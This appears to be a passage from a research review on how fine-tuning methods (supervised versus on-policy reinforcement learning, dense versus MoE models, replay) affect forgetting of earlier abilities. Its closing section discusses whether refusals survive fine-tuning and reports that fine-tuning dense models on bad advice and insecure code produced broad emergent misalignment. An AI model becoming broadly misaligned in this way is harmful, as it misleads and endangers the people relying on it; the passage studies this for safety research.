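Some training methods reduce forgetting without any old data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried many settings for each method and found that when the two methods scored the same on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better.

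They propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task move from those of the original model. Their measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. A developer can compute it without any data from old tasks.

To test the idea thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of labels were fully correct. Across both training methods, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

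The curve alone would show only a correlation, but the researchers also tested the relationship directly. They calculated which set of fully correct labels was closest to the original network's predictions and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So supervised training can protect old abilities as well as reinforcement learning does if its examples are close enough to what the model would already produce.

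A simple example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose a network shown an even digit answers "0" with probability 0.5, "4" with probability 0.1, and some odd digit otherwise. Sampling its answers and keeping only the correct, even ones gives "0" and "4" in proportions of 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats. Training examples that always say "4" are just as correct, but they give a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.3 nats. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the fully correct solution closest to the original model. The example and the proof both use the divergence of the new distribution from the old, while the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence of the old from the new. This difference is probably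 minor, since the divergence of new from old still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the small network.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured the change. Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning changes only a sparse part of a network, which would have been a kind of containment. They attribute this sparsity to a low-precision number format that rounded small updates to zero. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse and performance was the same. A model can evidently keep its old abilities while nearly all of its weights change slightly.

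### On-policy data

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar practical conclusion but were less sure about KL divergence. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, on general knowledge, or on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For supervised fine-tuning they used correct answers from a larger Llama model, and for reinforcement learning GRPO, a common algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models, and a negative loss means other tasks improved.

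| Model and new task | Gain, supervised | Loss on other tasks, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss on other tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

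The average loss on other tasks was about 25 points with supervised fine-tuning and half a point with GRPO. The losses in the NESTOR experiment are in different units, but the gap between these two training methods is far larger than the gap between dense and MoE models.

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, so Chen and colleagues removed the differences one at a time to see which reduced forgetting. Dropping the usual penalty on KL divergence made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that does not compare answers with one another learned less, but in most cases forgot about as little. This left on-policy data as the main explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues came to the same view after testing four training objectives on science questions. The two objectives that used the model's own current answers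 caused less forgetting, whether or not they also used wrong answers.

The training answers need not be perfectly up to date. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than generating answers at every step. However, supervised fine-tuning on answers that the original model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting.

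The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 in these experiments, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. In one comparison on general knowledge, Qwen 1.5B lost 14.0 points at a KL divergence of 3.0 when trained on its own early answers, but only 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2 when trained on the larger model's answers. Part of the disagreement may come from pooling different tasks. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 1B produced a divergence of 61 on instructions and 1,255 on Countdown, yet the losses on other tasks were similar, at 26.2 and 24.2 points. KL divergence may rank training runs on one task well without being comparable between tasks.

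On-policy training can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it is a poor way to teach a new language or a fact that the model has never seen. It also usually needs a reliable way to check answers. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, even a model trained with the equivalent of reinforcement learning began to forget when the target was far from what it initially produced.

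### Whether the benefits add up

The NESTOR experiment tested dense and MoE models, each with and without replay, so it directly shows how much MoE adds to replay. Without replay, the MoE model forgot 17% less than the dense one. Replay cut the dense model's forgetting by 72%. With replay, the MoE model's forgetting was 0.076, slightly above the roughly 0.072 expected if the two proportional reductions were independent.

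In absolute terms, however, using the MoE model instead of the dense one reduced forgetting by only 0.011 with replay, compared with 0.055 without it. Resistance to forgetting is therefore little reason to choose an MoE model when a developer can replay old data, and a somewhat stronger reason when they can't.

There is much less evidence about on-policy training. Chen and colleagues used only dense models, as did Shenfeld and colleagues in their main experiments, so neither study tested on-policy training with an MoE model. The closest evidence is a simulation in *Retaining by Doing* that was designed for another purpose. It represents a model's outputs as a curve with a peak for old knowledge, and training adds a peak for a new task. The model has either one adjustable component or two, with a weight that divides probability between them. The table shows how much overlap with the old peak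 was lost once overlap with the new one had risen by 0.9.

| Model | Trained on samples from the new task | Trained on its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two components | 0.12 | Almost none |

Two components reduced forgetting under both methods. In this case, on-policy samples helped only when there were two components. Training on samples from the new task alone moved probability away from the old component to cover the new peak, much as a router can send fewer inputs to an expert that hasn't changed.

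The comparison is only suggestive, because the components are peaks in a distribution of outputs rather than modules in an architecture, and the learning rates differed between some of the runs. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary language models already behave like the version with several components. If so, a dense model may already have the structure that on-policy training needs.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a dense and an MoE model with many settings and plotting forgetting against KL divergence for each. If the points fell on one curve, structure would reduce forgetting only by keeping the model's answers close to the original ones, and on-policy training could largely replace it. A lower curve for the MoE model would mean that separate experts also protect old abilities in some other way. Reinforcement learning may also behave differently in MoE models because it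 changes their routing, as *PR2* found in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

### Refusals and broad misbehaviour

None of these comparisons shows whether an MoE model keeps its refusals better than a matched dense model. The models in the NESTOR experiment had no safety training, and the SafeMoE experiments included no dense model. Chen and colleagues used dense models. They included two safety datasets among their other tasks, so it is plausible that on-policy training protects refusals, but they report an average over all those tasks.

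A fair comparison of emergent misalignment in MoE and dense models would have to match how well they learn the narrow task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned dense models of up to 32 billion parameters on bad advice and insecure code. In most cases, broad misalignment increased as training loss fell. When they tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, no run was clearly better aligned than another with a similar or higher training loss. An MoE model that had learned less of the bad advice would therefore look safer than a dense one, even if its separate experts had done nothing to contain the misalignment.
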